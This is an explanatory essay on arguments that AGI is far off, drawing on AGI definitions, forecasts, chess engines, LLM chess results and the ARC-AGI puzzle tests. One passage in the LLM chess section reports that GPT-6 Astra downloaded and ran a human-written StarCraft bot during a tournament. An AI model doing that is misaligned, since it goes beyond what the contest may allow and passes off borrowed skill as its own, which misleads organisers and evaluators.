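# Why skeptics argue that artificial general intelligence is far off: reproduction, embodiment and generalisation

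## What skeptics of near-term general AI claim, and what the claims mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all the kinds of work that people can. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they aim to build it, and some executives now say that it exists. But a number of researchers and philosophers expect it to take decades more, or doubt that anyone can build it at all. They give three main reasons: machines do not generalise as people do, lack a body that learns from the physical world, and cannot build, repair or copy themselves.

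The meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has changed. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces the term to a small community of researchers in the 1990s, a lean time for the field, who wanted to return to the old ambition of building a thinking machine. They expected machines to pass the human level eventually and saw nothing special about that level. Companies have since taken over the term, and many people now use it to mean an AI that surpasses everyone (superintelligence), or even one that is conscious.

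### Narrow AI, language models and agents

A narrow AI does one kind of task well and cannot carry the skill over to others. Musser points out that generality and level of ability are separate scales. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general but rather poor at most things.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, trained on very large amounts of text. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and a computer compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the values slightly to improve later predictions. Knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, so the network learns a good deal about the world as its predictions improve. Developers now add images and recorded actions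 to the training data.

An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. A person gives it a task, like finding a bug in a program. The model picks an action, such as running the program, receives the result, and picks another action, until it reports that the task is done. Agents matter here because a job usually consists of many steps, and a system that only answers questions cannot carry them out.

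### Three definitions of AGI

In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as systems that are highly autonomous and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) compare this with a more exact measure that Microsoft and OpenAI used in a leaked agreement, which was whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. A narrow product would meet that measure if it made enough money. Hanna and Bender conclude that the definitions mostly suit people trying to raise money for the technology.

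Other definitions cover only thinking. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey of experts, describes AGI as systems that equal or exceed people “across a wide range of cognitive tasks”. Stricter definitions require this for all, or virtually all, cognitive tasks.

The most demanding definitions also include physical work. WIRED's *What’s AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) describes two such tests. Steve Wozniak, a cofounder of Apple, asked when a machine could enter a stranger's house and make coffee. The machine would have to find the kitchen, open the right cupboard and work an unfamiliar coffee maker, without having practised in that house. Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed testing whether a system could work as an accountant, a construction worker or a marriage counsellor.

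Two imaginary systems show how far apart these definitions are.

| System | Most economically valuable work | All cognitive tasks | All tasks, physical ones included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that matches experts at every desk job but has no body | Depends on how one counts work | Meets it | Fails |
| Software and robots that outdo people at most ordinary jobs but cannot do original research | Meets it | Fails | Fails |

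The entry in the first row is unsettled because the charter's phrase “most economically valuable work” does not specify how to measure work. Office work counts heavily if the measure is wages in a rich country, but farming, building, cleaning and care count for much more if it is hours worked around the world. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

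### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that executives thought the release could mark the moment when AI equals human capabilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded than the headline. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called AGI a “gray, fuzzy thing” and thought it reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the word any longer and called it a “mission concept or spiritual concept”. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

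Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared after the launch that “AGI has arrived” (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second such announcement of the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of an agent called OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, although AGI is by definition general. His statement is weak evidence about Astra because he sells the chips and had both announced the milestone and dismissed it within six months.

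Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first language models. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made the same argument in 2023, because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas says LLMs have no clean boundary between language and reasoning, so a model that masters language gains an open-ended set of other abilities.

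*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) applied a standard closer to OpenAI's own charter. Bauschard, who writes about education, saw a major advance in computer use and rapid learning but no public evidence that Astra outdoes people at most economically valuable work, and called it “proto-AGI”. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term AGI, has used Astra and says that he could do everything it does, only more slowly. He finds that it lacks a creative spark, though a machine that does what an AI researcher does, and does it faster, sounds close to the human level. Agüera y Arcas and Bauschard can both be right about Astra, because Agüera y Arcas is judging its breadth and Bauschard its performance at work.

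### The three hurdles

Generalisation means doing well on cases unlike those seen in training. Skeptics hold that a machine does well only on cases close to its training distribution, the range of cases its examples came from, and fails where a person would improvise. They also point to how much material a machine needs. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would learn better from it.

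Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, gives the argument in AAAI (2025), the report of its panel on the future of AI research, that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that passively watching video does not teach an agent how to act. Some authors go further and hold that no mind can exist without a body.

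The argument from reproduction is the least familiar of the three. A living thing builds, repairs and copies itself using what surrounds it, whereas machines rely on people for chips, electricity and spare parts. Some skeptics believe that only systems that make themselves can be truly intelligent, and infer that machines cannot be. Others draw the practical conclusion that AI cannot replace people until it could survive and multiply if every human died.

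How much the last two hurdles matter depends on how AGI is defined. If it is defined by cognitive tasks, the clumsiness of robots is irrelevant unless a mind needs a body to think well, but under Wozniak's test that clumsiness is decisive. Not everyone who takes a hurdle seriously thinks it is permanent. The AAAI chapter on embodiment calls a body “essential to achieving real intelligence” in agents that live in the world, but finds no intrinsic obstacle to building such agents at the human level or beyond.

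### Impossible, out of reach, or slow

Skeptics also differ in how much they claim. The strongest claim is that nobody can ever build AGI. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue this on mathematical grounds, since they think no one can model open-ended situations well enough for a machine to handle them. A more modest claim is that current methods will not produce AGI, however much data and computing power companies add, so someone must first invent new ones. The most modest claim is that AGI is possible, perhaps even with known methods, but will take a long time.

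Skeptics who predict slow change may mean that AI's capabilities will improve slowly or that its effects on work will arrive slowly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI is a "normal technology" and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He makes an exception for some future break in the trend, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. His claim is mainly about how fast AI changes people's jobs, so one can accept it and still expect extremely capable models soon.

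Evidence against one of these claims can leave the others untouched. If a laboratory invented a new kind of system that learned a trade on the job, as an apprentice does, AGI would look much less likely to be impossible, but people who had called LLMs a dead end would feel confirmed. If LLMs instead kept improving quickly for two more years, people who predicted slow progress would have to revise their dates, but people who think LLMs will stop short of AGI could reply that they are only approaching their limit faster.

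Proof that LLMs had reached their limit would not show that AGI is far off, because researchers might find the missing method next year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Only an AGI built soon with today's methods would refute all three claims at once, and only for people who accepted the definition of AGI that it met.

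Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, finds that each of the main claims made by people who expect superintelligence soon similarly combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. A skeptic can accept the direction but dispute the speed and scale.

### What AI researchers said in 2025

A well-known survey supports the claim about current methods. AAAI surveyed its community for the panel report it published in March 2025 and received 475 responses. About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. In the survey, 76% said that “scaling up current AI approaches” was “unlikely” or “very unlikely” to produce AGI.

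The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is a typical account of the result, but its headline mentions only language models, while AAAI's question covered all current approaches. AAAI asked whether those approaches would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive, so someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who expects a new method to deliver it within five years would both naturally answer "very unlikely". The question also didn't cover whether a machine needs a body or must be able to copy itself. The field had no agreed definition or test of AGI, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind.

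The 76% may describe only the people who chose the theme of AGI, because respondents chose which themes to answer. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodiment. Three quarters of those who answered on embodiment agreed that it is important for the future of AI research, which is a much weaker claim than that it is necessary for AGI.

Finally, “current” referred to early 2025. The panel's researchers listed what systems of that time lacked, including long-term planning, memory of particular episodes and continual learning (picking up lasting skills while in use). It is debatable whether the models of late 2026 are scaled-up versions of the 2025 approaches or partly new, and the survey cannot settle this.

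### How many years “far off” is

Skeptics who call AGI far off usually say it is decades away. Taken literally, "decades" means at least two, which would put AGI in the mid-2040s at the earliest. The best-known forecasts as of November 2026 give much earlier dates.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Elsewhere they describe the second threshold as the automation of all white-collar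 work, so it belongs with the cognitive definitions of AGI.

Their biggest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A surprise of that size is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but it also suggests that the model was missing something, and the group has only tentative ideas about what. METR's estimate is also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

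*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their predicted dates after the METR report, and many others who remain skeptical. Ege Erdil's view is somewhere between the two. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises where Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project differed in their debate on 27 November. They discussed whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

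Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which means he gives even odds that it comes later. Full automation would ordinarily include manual work, and if Erdil means it that way, part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 arises because the two forecasts are for different milestones. He does expect AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

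## Chess programs: why mastery of one game did not bring general intelligence

For much of the twentieth century, researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence. Strong players seemed to plan, judge and imagine, so a machine that beat them would presumably have to do the same. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within a decade, and he helped design a program that imitated how grandmasters think. A computer did not beat the world champion until forty years after his prediction, and that program could only play chess.

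### Hofstadter's prediction

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expressed the old expectation that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. He thought such a program would be as moody as people and might turn down a game by saying, “No, I’m bored with chess. Let’s talk about poetry.” The psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that the best chess depends on a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts.

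In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though Kasparov won the match. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written soon afterwards, the computer scientist Davis recalled that Hofstadter's prediction had seemed far-fetched even in 1979, but he still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the individual moves, working out where the machine was weak and steering the games towards those weaknesses. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, but this did not refute Davis, who had already allowed that a later program might withstand such tactics and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable. He may well be right, but a chess match cannot test his claim, because either result is compatible with it.

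Hofstadter changed his view of chess rather than his view of the mind. “I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn’t,” he said after the 1996 match, in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. Music and literature, he now believed, required a soul. He was still unimpressed by Deep Blue in 2013. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him asking “so what?” about its play, since it explained nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

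*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces part of a June 2023 interview in which he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come near the human mind. Now part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He named Kasparov's defeat as an early event in a series that later included Go, translation and poetry.

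People often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, and Hofstadter did so in 1996. That was reasonable after a single surprise, because he had learned something about chess. A series of surprises in unrelated skills is harder to explain away one at a time, which is roughly what he concluded in 2023.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that researchers misread their early results. They committed what he called the first-step fallacy, assuming that because a program had taken a first step towards intelligence, more steps of the same kind would eventually achieve it. He credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared AI's optimists to people who would call the first monkey's climb up a tree progress towards landing on the moon.

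Success at one task does not by itself show progress towards general intelligence, but it may still be such progress. To find out, one has to look at what produced the success and ask whether the same thing would help with other tasks. Dreyfus also misjudged progress in chess itself. In 1965 he pointed out how badly computers played chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him.

Bar-Hillel's own field, machine translation, shows that the objection can be right about existing methods without ruling out later ones. In 1960 he argued that no program could reliably translate a sentence like "the box was in the pen", because a translator has to know that a box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. He was right that the methods of his day would not succeed, but today's language models handle such sentences easily, using a method that nobody had then.

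### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by looking ahead. From the current position it generated every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on, producing a branching tree of possible games. It could not follow most of these games to the end, so it stopped after a number of moves and scored the position at the end of each line, with a positive score if the position favoured its own side.

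Deep Blue then worked backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that suits them best. Suppose it is considering two moves. After the first, the opponent has replies that lead to scores of +0.5 and +0.2. After the second, the replies lead to +3 and −4. The second move could lead to the highest score, but the opponent would choose the reply that leads to −4. The second move is therefore worth −4 and the first +0.2, so Deep Blue plays the first.

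A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning made the search practical. If the program has scored one move at +0.2 and then finds a reply to a second move that leads to −4, it can ignore the other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve half-moves ahead without pruning would mean scoring about 3 × 10¹⁸ positions. If the program looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts this to about 4 billion. Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, or about 18 to 36 billion in three minutes. It used the extra capacity to follow forcing lines, such as long series of checks and captures, much further.

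The score came from an evaluation function, a formula that added up about 8,000 features of a position, like the safety of the king or a rook on an open file. IBM's engineers set the weight of each feature with help from grandmasters. They also built the formula into the 1997 machine's 480 chips, which were designed only to generate chess moves and score positions. The machine used a library of opening moves that grandmasters had prepared, and it could look up the answer for positions with only a few pieces left.

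None of this was useful outside chess. The chips could not add up a bill, and the 8,000 features were about kings, rooks and pawns. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer even elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever move to a white one. An IBM engineer had to sit opposite Kasparov and move the pieces, which illustrates Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

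The only general part of a chess program was its search algorithm, alpha-beta. It works in any game where two players take turns and see the whole board, but someone must supply the rules and a quick, reliable way to score a position, and nobody can supply either for most kinds of work.

Simon nevertheless called what Deep Blue did thinking. He told the Times that people solve problems by knowing where to look, and that Deep Blue also discarded useless possibilities. But alpha-beta discards a line only when logic shows that it cannot affect the result, so a search without this shortcut would pick an equally good move, only more slowly. Kasparov dismissed most moves without examining them, because he knew from experience that they were pointless. The philosopher John Searle, who denied that computers think, compared the victory to a pocket calculator's skill at sums. The comparison is fair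 about how narrow Deep Blue's abilities were, but it applies less well to the programs that came next.

### AlphaZero: a general way to learn, a separate player for each game

After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what the next arbitrary measure of machine intelligence would be, and suggested Go. Programs of Deep Blue's type played Go badly because a position has about 250 legal moves and nobody could write a good formula for who is ahead. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, solved the problem by having a neural network learn to judge positions. Its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017 its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games.

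AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, which serves as a hunch about what to play, and a single number between −1 and 1, which predicts the result. A search then tests the hunches. It runs through the tree of possible games hundreds of times, and at each position on the way down it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

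Here Q is the average predicted result of the lines tried so far after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search tries moves with a high P early. As n grows, the second term shrinks, and whether the search keeps trying the move depends more on its results. When the search reaches a new position, the network predicts the result from there, and the search uses that prediction to update the averages along the path. After the last run, the program plays the move it has tried most.

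AlphaZero used the same search in training. It began with a random network and played against itself. After each game, the training program adjusted the network so that the moves it suggested were closer to those the search had favoured, and its predictions were closer to the actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests alone, so the network always had a slightly stronger player to learn from. The improved network then made the next searches better. This cycle continued for 44 million games of chess, which took about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

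AlphaZero played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. By Simon's standard of selectivity, AlphaZero came much closer to thinking than Deep Blue had.

DeepMind used the same network design, search and training procedure for all three of AlphaZero's games, and people supplied only the rules. Although this method was general, each trained player was as narrow as Deep Blue. The network that had mastered chess could not play Go, so DeepMind had to train a new one from random values. DeepMind later worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine variants of chess, such as one without castling. It trained a new AlphaZero for each variant, whereas Kramnik could have played them all without further training.

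AlphaZero's method also has limits. It could play 44 million games because a computer can simulate chess perfectly with very little computation, and because the rules determine who has won. The method has also worked on problems outside games that have those properties. In 2022 DeepMind recast the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game, and a descendant of AlphaZero found some that mathematicians had missed. But an apprentice electrician can't practise on 44 million houses, and rewiring has no rule that defines success as clearly as the rules of chess do. So AlphaZero was a step towards general intelligence if the remaining problems can be turned into games, an assumption Dreyfus would have wanted justified.

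### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Even within a single game, a program with superhuman results can have surprising weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays better than any human. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed frozen throughout, so it could not learn from its defeats, while the adversary could use that network to predict KataGo's replies.

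The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to end the game early, at a point where a human referee would have given KataGo the win but the strict scoring rules for computer play did not. Go players were unimpressed by this win, which was close to a technicality. The second adversary, which did not exploit a scoring quirk, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group and then surrounded the ring. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

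The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and the ring attack could still succeed when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. The adversaries were not good at Go, and a human amateur could beat one that beat KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and then beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

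KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the updated versions. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version with a new form of the ring attack. The developer added more such positions in February 2024, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining about 65,000 positions per move. The paper also tested repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Each defence stopped the attacks used in its training but failed against new ones.

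The falling win rates suggest that the gap was narrowing, but it had not closed by May 2024, the date of the latest version tested. The tests cannot show how KataGo would perform with two more years of training.

For skeptics this is some of the clearest evidence about generalisation. Strong players don't build such rings, so few appeared in KataGo's training, but a program that had understood the basic idea of capture would have handled them anyway. According to the 2024 study, a human handles all these shapes easily. But the adversaries found the flaw only by playing an enormous number of games against an opponent that could not adapt. Nobody can run that experiment on a person, because a person who lost the same way twice would change tactics. The attacks therefore show both that KataGo's skill did not extend to odd positions and that a frozen network cannot recover during the match.

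### Language models at the chessboard

Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaZero and KataGo, LLMs were not built to play games, although their training text includes chess books and many recorded games. If general ability brings chess skill with it, as Hofstadter expected, LLMs should play well.

In 2025, language models played chess poorly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, against a chess engine of adjustable strength. The best of them, OpenAI's o3 at its low-effort setting, reached about 758 on the Elo scale, where casual players are often below 1,000 and grandmasters are around 2,500. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

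Newer models are better, though it's hard to say by how much. In 2025 Google and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, a contest with games played purely in text. According to Chessdom, the models had no tools and nothing to check that their moves were legal. A post quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* warned at the launch that LLMs played “not very well atm”. In early 2026 Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. Those ratings come from games between LLMs, so they don't show how well the top model would play against human players.

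Illegal moves are the more telling failure. In mid-2026 the most reliable general models still forfeited up to 8.5% of their games by making one, and weaker models up to about a third. Those figures predate GPT-6 Astra. People who know the rules rarely move a bishop through a pawn, but they can see the board. A model that receives only a list of moves has to work out where every piece stands, which is closer to playing blindfold.

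Some moves are scored as illegal only because they are written in a form the scoring program rejects. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts these as illegal but also reports them separately. They made up 14.4% of the answers from Claude Opus and 0.07% of those from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. A high rate of illegal moves therefore does not always mean that a model has failed to follow the position. *ChessArena* avoids some of this confusion with a separate test, in which the model gets a position and has to list every legal move of one piece.

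*ChessArena* reports that extra chess training brought a small open model, Qwen3-8B, close to the level of much larger reasoning models. A Princeton team took a different approach in October 2026 with Queen, which connects a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The connection lets the language model read the engine's representation of the board and explain its moves in words. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the engine network alone scored 2987 and the combination 2697. The language model without the engine scored 514 and lost all 32 of its games, which indicates that Queen's chess strength came almost entirely from the narrow chess network.

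An LLM can also play through a program that it writes. Textbooks explain alpha-beta search and Stockfish's code is public, so a coding agent can put together a working engine. It is less clear how strong an engine an agent could write without borrowing code, and it may well borrow if it can. During a StarCraft tournament in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra downloaded and ran a leading bot written by people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026). This may satisfy an employer who only wants the game won, if the rules allow it, but it doesn't show how well the model itself understands StarCraft.

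### What a chess rating is evidence of

A strong chess rating is evidence of general intelligence to the extent that a general system is more likely than a narrow one to achieve it. In 1979 Hofstadter thought a narrow system had almost no chance of playing that well, which made chess look like an excellent test. Deep Blue showed that a narrow system could do it. LLMs have since cast doubt on whether a general system would play well, because the broadest systems built so far play like casual amateurs unless they get special training or outside help. If anything, a rating of 2,700 now suggests that a system uses a chess engine.

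The same reasoning applies to any other single skill, and it is the part of the skeptics' case that chess supports best. It does not show that a system trained on nearly everything people have written is as narrow as Deep Blue. Judging that requires looking at many skills together, and here LLMs differ from any chess program. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, says that AIs now outdo most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. He adds that nobody had to build in self-reference, which Hofstadter's book had led him and many other readers to think was the secret of intelligence. LLMs can talk about chess and poetry without having first mastered chess, and they learned to do so in a way Hofstadter did not foresee.

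LLMs' poor chess does support a narrower complaint about how they learn. A child can learn the rules in an afternoon and then play legal chess, though badly. An LLM has been trained on many copies of the rules and on more games than any grandmaster has read, yet it may still lose track of a piece. Qwen3-8B's improvement only partly answers this complaint, because it came from more chess training, and skeptics object that machines need so much of it. The AI researcher François Chollet builds this objection into his definition of intelligence, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills and gives little credit for the skills it already has.

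## The ARC tests: measuring how well machines learn new puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of puzzle tests in which the solver has to discover each puzzle's rule. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series under the name ARC-AGI. For years, low scores on these tests were the best-known evidence that machines do not generalise as people do. By November 2026 the leading models were close to full marks on all three versions, and people were arguing instead about what a high score shows.

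### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a program's skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how it acquired the skill. In his view, developers can raise a program's skill without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue's 8,000 chess features, or by giving it almost unlimited practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero's 44 million games.

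Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays well must have learned the game using a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to something else. A program may have acquired its skill some other way. Chollet believes critics have a point when they respond to each new success by saying "that's not thinking", because the intelligence on display belongs to the researchers who built the program. He concluded that the only task that demonstrates intelligence is acquiring a broad range of new skills.

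### Chollet's definition

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills has four parts. The scope is the range of tasks in question. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases differ from those the system learned from. Leaving out some weighting terms, the formula is

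intelligence ≈ average, over the tasks in the scope, of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs become equally good at a new game, with skill 1 and generalisation difficulty 0.6. The first needed 1 unit of priors and 2 of experience, and the second needed 1 of priors and 29 of experience. The first scores 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 and the second 0.6 ÷ 30 = 0.02. By this measure, the first program is ten times as intelligent on this game, even though both play it equally well. If the test only repeated cases from training, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would both scores.

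Nobody can put actual numbers into the formula, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general procedure can calculate that length. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that researchers could measure the terms in other ways. The choice of measure matters a great deal for an LLM. Only information relevant to the task counts, so a model isn't penalised for being trained on cookery books, but it is unclear how much of its training data helps with a new puzzle.

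*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions Chollet's definition, which treats the two as the same thing. Employers may not care about efficiency. If AI companies could buy their models every skill that paid work requires, those models would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but score badly on Chollet's measure. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people want only the exact task specified. He thinks skill is the wrong measure for jobs like household robotics, where situations arise that no designer planned for.

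### A small puzzle

Chollet designed ARC around his definition of intelligence. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so priors should be similar for everyone. Each puzzle has only a few examples, which limits experience, and a different rule, which keeps generalisation difficult.

Real ARC puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The puzzle below, invented for illustration, is much smaller. Digits stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

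```
          Example 1      Example 2      Test

Input     2 . . .        . 5 . .        . . . 4
          . . 5 5        5 5 5 .        5 5 . .
          . . 5 .        . . . 3        5 5 . .

Output    . . . .        . 3 . .           ?
          . . 2 2        3 3 3 .
          . . 2 .        . . . .
```

In the first example, the shape made of 5s turns into 2s, and the single 2 in the corner disappears. In the second, the shape turns into 3s, so the rule can't simply be "turn every 5 into a 2". A rule that fits both examples is that the shape takes the colour of the lone cell, which then disappears. In the test, the block of 5s should become a block of 4s, with every other cell empty. Neither example contains a 4, so a solver that had only memorised which colour replaces which could not produce this answer.

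### How the three versions differ

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule of a grid puzzle | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | Learn and win a game without instructions |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds a puzzle | 5 minutes a puzzle | 7 minutes a game |
| Score | Share of answers exactly right | Share of answers exactly right | Levels completed, and actions used compared with people |

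The foundation describes the third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

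There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public set. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for an annual competition.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. For ARC-AGI-3, it brought 486 members of the public to a centre in San Francisco and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, which is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical participant could not have solved them all, so a model that scores near 100% does better than most of the people who took the test.

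### Scoring by number of actions

In ARC-AGI-3 a player earns more for finishing a level in fewer actions. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking and calculation do not count as actions. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but no more than 100% on a game.

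Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on those three levels, it scores 10%.

A middling score can therefore mean that a model failed or that it was slow, but a very low score must mean that it failed. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 1.7%. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it rarely got beyond the tutorial.

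### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did worse. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

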